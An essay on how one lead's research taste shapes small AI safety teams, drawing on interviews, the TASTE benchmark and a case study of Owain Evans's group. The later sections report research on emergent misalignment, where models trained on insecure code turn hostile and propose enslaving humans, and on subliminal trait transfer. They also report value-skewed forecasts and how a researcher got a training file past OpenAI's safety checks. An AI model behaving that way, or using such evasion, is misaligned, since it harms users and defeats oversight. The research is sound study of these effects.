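# One person's research judgment as the engine of small AI safety teams

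## What research taste is and why one person's might make a team fast

Research taste is a researcher's judgment in decisions that have no clear right answer, such as which problem to take up, which odd result to follow and when to stop. In AI safety, the field that studies how to prevent harm from advanced AI systems, many small groups depend on the taste of a single researcher, who decides what everyone else works on. Some of these groups produce results quickly, and a common explanation is that they spend no time arguing about what to work on next.

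The broad definition of taste comes from Neel Nanda, who works at Google DeepMind on interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internals. Many people use the word only for the choice of a problem, but Nanda's 2025 account extends it to every open-ended decision in a project, including which experiment would distinguish two hypotheses and which finding the paper should focus on. Taste in this sense draws on both intuition and explicit knowledge of the field. Nanda also includes conviction, but warns that people usually gain it well before their intuitions are good enough to justify it. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste*, a 2025 attempt to test language models for the same ability, adopts this definition and divides it into strategic taste, for choosing which problem to work on, and tactical taste, for choosing how to approach it.

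Research taste covers many kinds of decisions, as an invented project shows. Five people want to know whether a language model that writes out its reasoning relies on the steps it writes. They could have worked on a dozen other problems, and nobody can prove that this one was the best. They begin by deleting one step from each written argument and checking whether the model's answer changes. Usually the answer gets worse, but on 40 questions out of 1,000 it improves. That could be a bug in the marking script, chance, or an interesting finding, and someone has to decide whether to spend a week on it. If they pursue it, they also have to choose the next experiment. Deleting a step shortens the text, so a careful experimenter would add a comparison in which the team removes an irrelevant sentence of the same length, while a hastier one would go straight to a second model. Six weeks later the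 effect is solid in one model and absent in another, and the team has to decide whether to write it up, try a third model or drop the project.

These decisions differ in how soon anyone learns whether they were good. The comparison with the irrelevant sentence gives an answer overnight, but the team may not know for a year whether the problem was worth five people's time. Feedback time, the wait between choosing a direction and seeing evidence about the choice, is longest for the strategic decisions, and bad strategic decisions also waste the most work.

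### The claim, step by step

The lead of a team is the person whose judgment settles what the team works on, whatever that person's job title. A team has concentrated taste when one lead's research taste sets its direction and the others carry it out. The argument that such a team will be fast runs roughly like this:

1. One person decides what the team works on.
2. The team therefore spends no time negotiating its direction.
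3. The same judgment lies behind every project, so later projects build on earlier ones.
4. The staff come to know what the lead would want and settle smaller questions without asking.
5. So the team gets from idea to result sooner than an equally able team whose members decide together.

Software engineers have known a version of this for decades. In a passage from *The Mythical Man-Month*, reproduced in the University of Warwick's *Conceptual Integrity*, Fred Brooks preferred "a few good minds" for efficiency and a coherent design, but admitted that large systems need many hands. Ge, in *CS190 Essay*, approvingly quotes a stronger claim, that the design must come from "one mind, or from a very small number of agreeing resonant minds". But the parts of a software system have to fit together, whereas two papers from the same research group can start from different premises and both be useful.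 Brooks's reasoning therefore applies to research only to the extent that a group's projects share code, data or questions.

A list of authors can't show that one person decides what a team works on, because it doesn't record who chose the topic. Better evidence would be staff accounts of projects they wanted but the lead turned down, or projects the lead pushed through despite their doubts.

Relying on one person's judgment saves a team much negotiation only if its members would otherwise disagree about direction and take a long time to settle it. Such disagreement seems common. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) found that experienced safety researchers often differ over which of two proposals is better. But the time saved can explain only a limited speedup. If a team spends a fraction *f* of its working hours settling its direction, eliminating those hours while changing nothing else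 speeds it up by a factor of 1/(1 − *f*). With *f* at one tenth, the team becomes about 11 per cent faster. To become twice as fast, it would have to have been spending half its hours deciding what to do, which would be unusual for a research team.

Discussion can also save more time than it takes. If a project lasts twelve weeks and a debate beforehand takes one, the debate saves time on average if it lowers the chance of a wasted project by more than one in twelve, or about eight percentage points. It may well not lower the chance that much for a lead with excellent judgment, and for most other leads it is far from obvious whether it would.

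A research lead can be fast and still discuss projects with others. *How I select alignment research projects* (2024) describes the routine of Ethan Perez, who leads a team at Anthropic and supervises many outside collaborators. He often spends a day on first experiments, writes up the results and the motivation, and sends the document to colleagues inside and outside the company. At other times he circulates a two-page plan before running any experiments. He reads the comments and then decides himself whether to go on. The most useful comment is often that the project would not matter much even if it succeeded.

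Two episodes from the same interview give conflicting evidence on whether one person's judgment makes a team fast. In one, Perez was paying contractors to write test questions that probe models for undesirable traits, and each round took about a week. On a Friday Perez told the collaborators that a language model would write the questions instead, and by the end of the weekend the team had hundreds of working tests without needing a meeting. In the other, Perez was combing through large datasets for hard questions during an internship at DeepMind when a colleague who was not in charge suggested having a language model generate them. That suggestion changed the project's direction within the week and sped up the work.

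Perez's advice suggests another source of speed, which is shorter experiments. Perez considers it a warning sign if an experiment takes more than a day to give a result, and a worse one if the first result takes a month of preparation. A lead who picks only quick experiments will look fast however the team makes decisions. A reader objected below the interview that choosing what is quick, and what other people already talk about, yields mediocre projects that someone else would have done anyway. Perez replied that some promising lines of work lack people to carry them out, and that anyone who dislikes the resulting research should ignore the advice. A count of papers per year can't settle this disagreement, because it measures pace and not whether the work was worth doing.

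Evidence that successive projects build on each other would be a run of studies in which later ones reuse the data, methods or findings of earlier ones and would have taken longer without them. This would still need a comparison with a group of equals, which can also follow up its own results. To test whether staff know what the lead would want, each person could write down, before the lead speaks, the choice they expect the lead to make. If the idea is right, people who have been on the team for a year should guess better than newcomers and interrupt the lead less.

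### The 2024 MATS interviews

The field's clearest description of concentrated taste comes from MATS, a fellowship programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors for about three months. For *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, yams (a pen name), Jones and colleagues held 31 anonymous interviews with senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and others in the winter and spring of 2024 to learn what kinds of people safety organisations needed. They sorted researchers into three loose types.

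Connectors originate research agendas. They link theory to experiment and choose their experiments based on a high-level picture of the problem. Examples include Paul Christiano and Buck Shlegeris. Iterators run experiments quickly and learn from each result what to try next. Perez is the central example and Nanda is another. Amplifiers can do research themselves but contribute most by managing and supporting other people, sometimes as deputy to a colleague with stronger taste. Experienced researchers often fit more than one description, as yams and colleagues acknowledge, and Iterators can develop good taste through long practice, so a lead doesn't have to be a Connector.

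In small organisations, however, the lead was usually a Connector. Most small labs, on this account, began when a single Connector with a concrete vision wanted a team to help pursue it. These labs were keen to hire Iterators, and after them machine learning engineers, but had very little demand for another Connector. Asked whether their organisation could use another "big ideas" person, one interviewee said "the ideas would have to be really good". In the discussion below MATS's *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, one of its writers added that many interviewees had asked for something like 50 more Iterators, 10 Amplifiers to manage them and one or two Connectors. Those proportions imply a field with plenty of research directions and too few people to pursue them, but they may be shifting. In 23 further interviews in late 2025, MATS found that most technical organisations expected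 Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over routine experiments.

Some of the 2024 interviewees thought that people with more vision and taste tended to be worse at collaborative skills such as compromise. If this were true in general, small labs would have a reason to let one person decide, because strong researchers would make poor negotiators. The evidence is thin, since it comes from several people at growing organisations who were having trouble finding an Amplifier with good research taste. Hiring can create this pattern even if vision and willingness to compromise are unrelated among researchers at large. If an organisation considers only candidates who are outstanding in at least one of the two, it excludes people with neither strength, so all the remaining candidates who lack vision are good at compromise.

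How the interviewees then hired matters more for concentrated taste than whether they were right. They looked for people with strong soft skills and some familiarity with AI safety, and passed over people with firm opinions on strategy who might not cooperate as readily with the existing leadership. The leaders could supply the vision themselves. An organisation that hires this way will have less friction, but also fewer people inclined to tell the lead that a project is a mistake.

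However, the same interviewees said that Connectors were more likely than Iterators to cling to a first idea, and that they needed argument. The good ones refined their views by regularly debating many other researchers. A small lab's staff may therefore be able to skip a long discussion only because the lead has already had it elsewhere.

All of this comes from impressions shared in interviews in 2024, which MATS staff summarized as a consensus. The interviews are decent evidence that one person set the direction in most small safety labs at that time. Nobody timed the labs or compared them with groups that decided together, so the interviews don't show whether this made the labs faster.

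### Size, authority and skill

Concentrated taste often occurs with small team size, formal authority and individual skill, so people can easily credit one of them with the effect of another. A team can have any one of the four without the others.

A team of eight at Arcadia Impact in London began with an application for funding to work alongside the alignment team of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, rather than with a founder's agenda (Draganov and Robertson, *Learnings from starting an AI safety research team*, 2026). To choose seven researchers who would start at about the same time, the organisers paid 50 applicants about $200 each to spend four hours on a research proposal, and marked the proposals without knowing who had written them. They were in effect screening every recruit for taste, which a lab has less reason to do if it only wants people to carry out one person's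 ideas. Small teams also have other advantages, such as short meetings and little paperwork, that would make them quick even if their members voted on every project.

A director can hold all the formal authority, which is control of the budget, and still let each researcher pick a topic. In another group, the director may handle money and hiring while a scientist with no managerial title settles every research question. That scientist is then the lead.

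Individual skill is the hardest factor to separate from the effect of having one person decide. The invented project depended on four decisions: the problem, the anomaly, the experiment and the stopping point. Someone with a 90 per cent chance of getting each one right, independently, gets all four right about 66 per cent of the time. With a 70 per cent chance, it is 24 per cent. A team with the better decider would finish far more good projects, and an observer might credit the lack of negotiation when the cause was the lead's good choices. The same person might do as much good as a persuasive member of a team of equals. A lead with poor taste can also control decisions just as fully, and the team will then move quickly in the wrong direction.

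### Three risks

If the lead leaves, the team loses the person who knew what it should do next. The lead may also be wrong for a long time without anyone objecting, because the staff joined to carry out the lead's ideas and it can take a year to learn whether a problem was a good choice. The lead's judgment may also be hard to pass on, because much of it is tacit knowledge, which a person can use but cannot fully write down as instructions. In its late-2025 interviews, MATS found taste to be perhaps the hardest skill to cultivate.

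## An experiment on how far safety researchers agree about what is worth doing

A lead can spare a team arguments only if its members would otherwise have had them. The best measurement of how often safety researchers disagree about proposals comes from TASTE, a test that Baig and colleagues built to see whether AI models can judge safety research. Nobody had carried out the proposals in the test, so the correct answers had to be based on the preferences of experienced researchers. To know whether those answers could be trusted, Baig and colleagues had to measure how far the researchers agreed.

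The team began with 93 project proposals that researchers at Anthropic, the safety organisation Redwood Research and the UK AI Security Institute had written for a four-month fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, inferred questions that might have prompted these proposals. The team added some questions of its own and kept 45 in total. The model then wrote 80 new proposals for each question, and several rounds of mostly automatic grading cut them to three per question, or 135 in all. In one proposal, a team would build a monitoring system around an AI model and measure whether the model gets better at attacking the system after reading transcripts of its own earlier work inside it.

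Ten researchers from MATS and from Constellation, a research centre for AI safety, judged the proposals. They had six months to four years of experience. Four of them judged the proposals for each question. They first worked alone, scoring each proposal from 1 (typical output of a language model) to 5 (worthy of a full-time safety researcher) and rating their confidence as weak, medium or strong. They then split into two pairs, and the members of each pair discussed their differences and scored again. For every fifteen proposals, they had 90 minutes alone and 60 minutes together, or ten minutes per proposal.

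Baig and colleagues counted agreement only between people who had not talked to each other. They checked whether the members of the other pair also preferred the proposal that one researcher's scores favoured. Random choices would agree 50 per cent of the time.

| Confidence of the first researcher | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
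| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

The headline result is that agreement rose from 53 to 68 per cent. This compares everyone's first judgments with only the confident judgments after discussion, so it mixes the effect of talking with the effect of excluding unsure judgments. Among confident judgments, agreement was already 59 per cent before the discussions. Across all judgments, it fell slightly afterwards. The researchers also restated their confidence after talking, so the 59 and 68 per cent figures cover different sets of judgments.

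The conversation itself may have helped. When Baig and colleagues averaged each confident researcher's first score with the partner's, agreement with outsiders was 57 per cent, compared with 68 per cent after the two had talked. But the 68 per cent comes from only 58 comparisons, so sampling error alone is about 12 points either way.

The raters had instructions to give two proposals the same score when they had no real preference, and the analysis leaves out every comparison in which either rater did so. A team with one free month and two possible projects has to choose. If the raters had also had to choose in those cases, their agreement would probably have been even closer to chance.

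For the final benchmark, the team kept 92 pairs of proposals that one confident researcher had scored at least two points apart, with no proposal appearing more than ten times. Other researchers agreed with the first one on 77 per cent of the 85 pairs where they had a preference. For many pairs, no other researcher had scored both proposals, so this estimate picks a scorer for each proposal at random and compares the two scores. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, Baig and colleagues found 83 per cent agreement. The 77 per cent figure could have been anywhere between 70 and 82, depending on which pairs the ten-appearance limit removed. One researcher supplied the preferred answer for 38 of the 92 pairs.

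Safety researchers agree fairly well when one of them sees a large difference in quality. But a team mainly needs a lead to choose among projects that all look respectable, and on those choices the ten researchers agreed little more often than chance. Raters also agreed only about half the time when they compared some of the AI-written proposals with paraphrased human ones, without discussion, which suggests that the low agreement wasn't just because AI-written proposals are hard to tell apart.

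### Why they disagreed

Baig and colleagues recorded the conversations and had Claude Fable 5, a later Anthropic model, sort 129 disagreements by their main cause. In 17 per cent, one person had misread the proposal; in 6 per cent, both found the text confusing; and in 9 per cent, one person didn't know about relevant earlier work. Together these make up about a third of the disagreements, and a short conversation can clear up most of them.

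Another 23 per cent of the disagreements came from different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique would still work in new situations. Only an experiment could settle these. In 21 per cent, the two people weighted importance, feasibility and originality differently, which is not something an experiment can resolve. A further 5 per cent were about how well a proposal answered its question, and the rest had various other causes.

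One pair of researchers argued over a plan to check whether attempts to talk a model out of its safety training leave detectable traces. One liked it as a simple first step, while the other thought it unoriginal and preferred a different proposal. By the end they understood each other well, but their rankings had barely changed.

In a case like that, more discussion mostly takes up time, and the lead may as well decide. But a lead who decides alone misses the conversation that would have revealed a misreading, and misreadings were nearly as common as disagreements about what matters.

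### One lead against a vote of three

A little arithmetic shows when a quick decision by one person is worth more than a slower one by several. Suppose that one of two proposals really is better, and that each judge picks it with probability *p*, independently and without ties. Two judges agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = *p*² + (1 − *p*)²

Agreement of 53 per cent then implies that *p* is about 0.62. A majority of three such judges is right if at least two of them are, which has probability *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*), or about 68 per cent. These figures are rough because 50 and 58 per cent are both within the sampling error of the 53. Agreement of 50 per cent would make *p* 0.5, which is pure guessing, and agreement of 58 per cent would make it 0.70.

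We can add invented decision times, in which a lead takes one working day to choose a project and a group of three takes three days to discuss and vote. If each choice leads to a ten-day experiment, the lead makes about 14.1 good choices in a year of 250 working days and the group makes 13.1. If each choice leads to a sixty-day project, the lead makes 2.55 and the group 2.70.

The time the lead saves on decisions outweighs the time lost to extra bad projects as long as a bad project takes less than about 21 working days. To get one good project, the lead has to start 1.61 projects on average and the group 1.47, so the lead starts about 0.14 more bad projects for each good one. But the lead spends 1.6 days on decisions for each good project, 2.8 days less than the group's 4.4.

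The length of the good projects doesn't enter into this calculation, because they take the same time whoever chose them. Suppose that good projects run for sixty days but the team can recognise a bad one and drop it after ten. The lead is then slightly ahead again, with 3.69 good projects a year against 3.62. The result depends on how long a bad choice goes unnoticed. Perez's habit of starting with experiments that take a day therefore also reduces the time lost when one person chooses badly.

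Results from automated research give some support for trying things out early. Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, had a model choose which of an AI agent's candidate solutions were worth running in full. Choosing by reasoning alone raised the agent's average score on a set of machine learning tasks from 0.684 to 0.711. When the model could also run small pilot experiments first, the score reached 0.729.

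The break-even point moves a long way if the assumptions about the judges change.

| Assumption | Lead is right | Vote is right | Vote wins if a bad choice costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three equal, independent judges | 62% | 68% | 21 days |
| All three share the lead's view half the time | 62% | 65% | 42 days |
| Better lead, who stays out of the vote | 70% | 68% | never |
| Better lead, who votes with two colleagues | 70% | 72% | 84 days |

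A lead who is right 70 per cent of the time is more accurate than a vote of three ordinary colleagues, and faster. If the lead joins the vote, the group is slightly more accurate than the lead alone, but the two extra days it takes are worthwhile only for commitments that could go wrong unnoticed for about four months. That is often true of choosing a research agenda but almost never of choosing the next experiment.

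Voting also helps less when colleagues make the same errors as the lead. If they always saw things as the lead does, voting would take two days and change nothing. The ten TASTE researchers can't have shared many errors, since that would have pushed their agreement well above 53 per cent, but they weren't a team. People who joined a lab because they liked its agenda, and who have spent two years working on it, probably agree with the lead much more often, so their votes add less information.

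The calculation leaves out some advantages of a group. Discussion, unlike a vote, can correct a misreading. A group can also continue earlier experiments while it argues, so it needn't be idle during three days of discussion.

### Agreement is not correctness

The formula assumes that researchers agree because they recognise the better proposal. Tests of experts' forecasts against actual results give reason to doubt it.

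In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) took pairs of methods that a published paper had compared, hid the results and asked which method had won on most of the tests. Five researchers in natural language processing judged each of 45 difficult pairs in fields they knew, spending about nine minutes on each. Their majority was right 48.9 per cent of the time. Wen and colleagues also picked out the best researcher on each topic after seeing the answers, and these researchers averaged 60 per cent. That is no evidence that any of them had skill at predicting results, because picking the best of five random guessers in the same way would give nearly 70 per cent.

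The experts agreed with their own majority 75.1 per cent of the time, compared with the 69 per cent expected from five people tossing coins. The chance figure is this high because each person's vote counts towards the majority. The experts had some opinions in common, but these didn't help them predict which method would score higher. One common mistake was to favour the more mathematically complex method. Predicting which method scores higher is a narrower task than deciding which project is worth doing, but it is the part of that decision that is easiest to check.

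A starker example comes from web design, where companies show visitors two versions of a page to see which works better. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), a company's study of its own prediction product, fifteen practitioners guessed the winners of 50 such tests. They were right 48.5 per cent of the time, and their majority picked the winner in 24 of the 50. Yet they agreed strongly, on roughly 77 per cent of the tests if they chose each version equally often. By the formula, that much agreement would mean each of them was right 87 per cent of the time. The formula fails here because they made the same mistakes. By the study's estimate, the fifteen opinions were about as informative as 1.8 independent ones.

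Researchers also agreed on 77 per cent of TASTE's final pairs, so we can't tell from that figure alone whether they were right. They may well have been, since telling a strong proposal from a weak one is easier than guessing which web page sells more. Finding out would require running a good number of the proposals.

Confidence is an uncertain guide too. In *SciPredict* (2026), scientists who forecast the results of experiments in the natural sciences were right only about 20 per cent of the time overall. They were right about 80 per cent of the time on questions they considered predictable, against 5 per cent on those they thought only an experiment could answer. The web practitioners' confidence did not track their accuracy in this way, and their confident guesses were right 49.3 per cent of the time. The scientists did well where results followed from established principles. AI safety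 has few of those, so a lead's confidence probably deserves less trust than a chemist's.

### Models as judges of research proposals

If a model could judge proposals the way a team's lead does, the team would lose less when the lead left. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models released between October 2025 and July 2026 on the 92 pairs. Fable 5 did best, choosing the researchers' preferred proposal 60 per cent of the time, and Kimi K3, a Chinese model, did so 59 per cent of the time. Most of the others were indistinguishable from chance, and with so few pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten points. Fable 5's score rose from 48 per cent at its lowest reasoning setting to 60 per cent at its highest.

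Part of the shortfall arose because Fable 5 tended to prefer whichever proposal answered the question more directly, although judges were told to ignore that. It was right on 69 per cent of pairs whose proposals answered different questions, but only 31 per cent of the time on the 18 pairs that answered the same question, when it could see the question. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models on these 18 pairs by 17 points on average.

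A reader pointed out to Baig and colleagues that the comparison with people isn't quite fair, because the researchers had talked with a colleague before answering, while each model judged alone. One of the team agreed that it would be more accurate to say that models did worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion.

To replace a lead, a model would have to predict what one particular person would choose. The models' instructions in the main test were to predict the scores of one specific, anonymous researcher. With examples of the researchers' earlier ratings, Kimi K3 rose from 59 to 66 per cent, but Opus 5 fell from 51 to 41 per cent. The models' explanations often relied on crude rules, such as which techniques a researcher seemed to like.

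More data may help a model predict one person's choices. In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) had two doctoral students each rate 2,000 AI-written research ideas and trained a separate model on each student's ratings. On new requests, the models picked the idea that their own student preferred in 77 and 80 per cent of pairs. Each model also predicted the other student's choices about 75 per cent of the time, so most of what it had learned was not specific to one student. The ideas came from five AI models of very different strength, which probably made many pairs easy. Models trained on ratings from other AI systems predicted the students' choices in only 46 to 67 per cent of pairs.

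A perfect copy of a lead's preferences would help if the lead left, but it would also repeat the lead's mistakes. Training on results avoids this. Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier comparisons with known winners and let it search the literature. It then got 64.4 per cent of the 45 difficult pairs right, compared with 48.9 per cent for the experts' majority choice. Before training, it had done no better than guessing. Safety research has no comparable stock of past decisions with known results, because many of its projects concern AI systems that don't exist yet.

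Models already do well when researchers choose the problem and results come quickly. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave models and human experts eight machine learning problems and let them design experiments for a separate AI agent to run. Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model than any in the TASTE study, matched the best human attempts with less than half the computing time. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, an earlier model, Opus 5.0, became about half as efficient, though with so few problems that could be chance.

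In *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), six AI models read recent papers, proposed five experiments on each and ranked them. Another agent then attempted all 415 experiments. AI judges rated nearly half of them sound, valuable and new, but Kanke found no evidence that the experiment an agent ranked first was better than the one it wrote down first. Groups of agents that drafted proposals separately and then criticised the drafts cost about 50% more than single agents, and their proposals were not clearly better. Kanke also cites a 2026 assessment of four leading AI companies by the evaluator METR, which found no evidence that any of them relied on agents to set research agendas.

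## Truthful AI: a run of findings from a group led by Owain Evans

Truthful AI, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, is probably the strongest case in AI safety for building a team around one person's research judgment. Owain Evans founded and leads it, and its core staff appears to be small. He and his collaborators have published a series of surprising results about how language models learn. Most of these results address the question of what a model picks up from its training data beyond what the data states.

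Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) dates the group to 2022, when Evans left the University of Oxford for Berkeley. Grant records suggest it took shape more gradually. In April 2023 the funder Open Philanthropy recommended $408,971 for salaries, office space and computing on a single project that Evans led, according to Good Ventures' *AI Safety Support*. A separate grant supported the new group itself. An early Open Philanthropy listing gave that grant as $838,620, and by July 2025 Good Ventures listed it as $1,652,076.

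Author affiliations suggest that Truthful AI is small. Its 2025 paper on subliminal learning had eight authors, including three from Truthful AI. A 2026 paper in *Nature* had nine, including two from Truthful AI. The others came from universities, other safety organisations and fellowships. Evans names 39 people he has mentored since 2016, many through MATS, and only two of them now work at Truthful AI.

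Ten papers from Evans's own list cover the main results up to August 2025. The author counts include Evans.

| Date | Paper | Authors | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | *The Reversal Curse* | 7 | Models trained on "A is B" can't answer who B is |
| 2024 | *Connecting the Dots* | 7 | Models state a rule that no single training example reveals |
| 2024 | *Me, Myself, and AI* | 9 | A test of what models know about themselves |
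| 2024 | *Looking Inward* | 9 | Whether models can learn about themselves by introspection |
| January 2025 | *Tell Me About Yourself* | 6 | Models describe habits they acquired in training |
| February 2025 | *Emergent Misalignment* | 8 | Training on insecure code makes a model broadly malicious |
| June 2025 | *Thought Crime* | 4 | The same effect in models that reason in writing |
| July 2025 | *Subliminal Learning* | 8 | Models pass on traits through unrelated data |
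| July 2025 | *Persona Vectors* | 5 | Internal controls for traits such as flattery |
| August 2025 | *School of Reward Hacks* | 5 | Training on harmless cheating leads to worse behaviour |

The group followed these with *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), a 2025 project that trained models to describe what is happening inside a model, and a 2026 paper on "value leakage". In one example from the 2026 paper, Claude models gave the AI bubble a lower probability of bursting when the user was thinking of investing in Anthropic, which makes Claude.

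Evans is the last author on nine of the ten papers in the table, the usual position for a supervisor. He credits other people with running several of the projects. In a 2024 interview, *Owain Evans on Situational Awareness and Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, he said that Rudolf Laine led *Me, Myself, and AI* and that Johannes Treutlein led *Connecting the Dots* with Dami Choi. These credits don't show who chose the research questions, though.

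### One question, many papers

The best evidence for Evans's influence is how closely the projects follow from one another. *Connecting the Dots* trained models on examples that each showed one coin flip, or one input and output of a hidden function. No single example revealed the coin's bias or the function, but the models could often state it. *Tell Me About Yourself* extended this work to models' own behaviour. A model trained on choices such as taking a 50 per cent chance of $100 over a guaranteed $50 described its approach as "bold" and "risk-seeking", although the training data contained no such words.

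Emergent misalignment came out of an extra experiment for that paper. The training data that produced it always contained some narrow bad behaviour, so Evans and his colleagues wondered whether entirely harmless data could have a similar effect. In *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he described training a model on 90 innocuous facts that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a taste for Wagner. The model then gave its name as Adolf Hitler and expressed his political views, which the researchers had carefully kept out of the data.

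The projects build on one another, as one would expect when one person's judgment guides them, and they share materials as well as ideas. The emergent misalignment paper used TruthfulQA, a test that Evans and two colleagues had built in 2021. One of the teacher models in the subliminal learning paper was trained on insecure code, as models in the emergent misalignment paper had been.

### How a failed experiment became emergent misalignment

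Jan Betley had worked as a software developer for over a decade before he moved into AI safety in 2023, according to MATS's *Truthful AI*. He describes the discovery in *Finding Emergent Misalignment*. He and his colleagues had submitted *Tell Me About Yourself* to a conference with a deadline of 1 October 2024. They could have published it soon afterwards but decided to run more experiments first. Their backlog of failures included a plan to train a model to write insecure code and then ask it whether it knew the code was insecure. That plan had failed because OpenAI's automatic checks rejected the training file.

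Betley tried again, although it was a low priority and he spent the first month after the deadline on other things. He removed examples with telltale names such as "evil_payload". He then had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rate how suspicious each example would look to a layman, and searched for the cut-off that kept the most examples while passing OpenAI's checks.

While trying out the trained model, he asked it how aligned it was with human values, and it gave much lower ratings than the original model. His wife Anna Sztyber-Betley, a computer scientist at the Warsaw University of Technology, suggested asking it for a napalm recipe. It refused. They then asked it for three thoughts about humans and AIs, and after some attempts they got a clearly hostile answer.

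Betley thinks they were very lucky. The effect is very weak with 2,000 training examples instead of 6,000, so a stricter check at OpenAI would probably have hidden it. The experiment was about code, and he doesn't know why he asked about alignment. Even the final wording of the "three thoughts" question gets a misaligned answer only about 5 per cent of the time. If the early wording worked equally well, someone who asked ten times had about a 40 per cent chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of seeing at least one such answer.

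The full experiment ruled out several simpler explanations. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes training GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. The trained model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. It also gave misaligned answers, such as proposing that AIs should enslave humans, to 20 per cent of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. Quanta Magazine reported a rate of 5.9 per cent on a larger set of questions.

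The team compared this model with three others. They trained one on secure code and another to comply with harmful requests. They trained the third on the same insecure code, but with the user asking for it, for instance for teaching. None of the three became misaligned in a similar way. The third comparison is the most informative because only the apparent intention had changed. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the original model learned something about the kind of assistant that would secretly insert a flaw into a user's program.

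Betley returned to the experiment no earlier than November 2024, and the first version of the paper came out less than four months later, in February 2025. *Nature* received the longer version in April, accepted it in November and published it in January 2026.

It is harder to say whose judgment deserves the credit. The contribution note in *Nature* credits Betley and Sztyber-Betley with the initial finding and Evans with supervising the project. Betley decided to retry the failed experiment, and he doesn't mention Evans in his account. Evans did tell Quanta Magazine that "we thought, maybe it really is misaligned, and we should explore this", but the quote doesn't establish who decided to turn an odd answer into a paper. The documents suggest that the two collaborators had the judgment to notice an anomaly and pursue it, while working within a programme on models' knowledge of themselves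 that Evans had pursued for years. It is reasonable to infer that he chose the programme, given his earlier papers and the grants for research under his leadership.

Betley also had no need to negotiate. He had an idea for a cheap experiment and ran it. A group of equals that let its members try things without asking could have moved just as fast.

### Nobody saw it coming

Evans's group ran a small survey to see whether people could predict the result, without telling them that the group had already found something surprising. Evans told 80,000 Hours that the respondents did not expect the result and that he knows of no theory that had predicted it. He had informally polled alignment researchers about *Connecting the Dots* in the same way. They said that most of what the paper went on to show wouldn't work, and most of the results surprised Evans too.

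Failure to predict one result is weak evidence about the people asked. Most strange ideas about language models probably fail, so a researcher who doubts all of them will usually be right but will miss the rare exception. A better survey would mix real results with invented ones and check whether people could tell them apart. In 2024 Evans wanted stronger evidence that his results were surprising.

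The survey does count against the idea that the group succeeds because Evans can foresee results that other people can't. If he has unusual taste, it is in choosing areas where surprises are likely and recognising them when they appear. Evans says the group also found another result by accident, while trying to understand some odd results. They trained a model on about 200 examples of obsolete bird names, and it began to behave as if it were living in the nineteenth century. When asked for a recent invention, it might name the electric telegraph.

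A committee that approved only experiments it expected to work would probably have rejected these. It might have allowed them if it had also given each member a few days a month for long shots, which would have been enough for experiments that needed so few resources.

### Subliminal learning

The second large finding of 2025 partly fits the same pattern. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a "teacher" model to love owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They filtered the output to leave only numbers, then trained a "student", a fresh copy of the original model, on those sequences. The student also came to prefer owls, naming them about 60 per cent of the time, according to 80,000 Hours. Misalignment spread in the same way, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

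The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models, which suggests that the numbers carry no hidden message that any reader could decode. Cloud and colleagues also proved that one small enough training step on a teacher's output moves the student towards the teacher, provided that both started from the same parameters. A simplified version shows why. Suppose the teacher differs from the original model by a small change in parameters Δ, and let *J* be the matrix that describes how the model's outputs on the training inputs respond to such changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the original's by about *J*Δ. A small step that reduces the student's squared error moves its parameters in the direction *J*ᵀ*J*Δ, and

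Δ · *J*ᵀ*J*Δ = ‖*J*Δ‖² ≥ 0

so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the inputs are about.

As with emergent misalignment, people early in their safety careers did much of the work, and Evans was the last author. But Alex Cloud and Minh Le, who contributed equally, were fellows in a programme run by Anthropic, and the Anthropic researcher Samuel Marks was also an author. The project came out five months after the first paper on emergent misalignment. It could easily have grown from that paper, because Betley and colleagues had also trained models on numbers from a model told to be evil, but this is an inference from the two designs. The published summary doesn't record who thought of trying owls and numbers, so this case shows that the group could produce a second surprising result quickly, but not that Evans chose the question.

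Other researchers have since disputed how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves compute by training only a small set of added parameters. The theorem doesn't depend on LoRA, so the dispute matters most for how strong the effect is in large models. Cloud and colleagues found the effect most reliably through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which trains a copy of a model on a customer's examples. The service makes these experiments quick, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how it works, which makes the results harder to explain.

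### Choosing questions and supervising people

In the 2024 interview, Evans said that he comes up with ideas by setting aside time to think about how language models work, mostly alone with pen and paper or a whiteboard, without running experiments or reading. He also gets ideas from conversations with people outside a project. He looks for subjects that need both conceptual work and experiments, such as self-awareness in AI, which people had discussed for years without a full definition or a way to measure it. His training suits this kind of problem, since he studied analytic philosophy and philosophy of science and later ran experiments on human cognition. He also tries not to get too caught up in the experiments.

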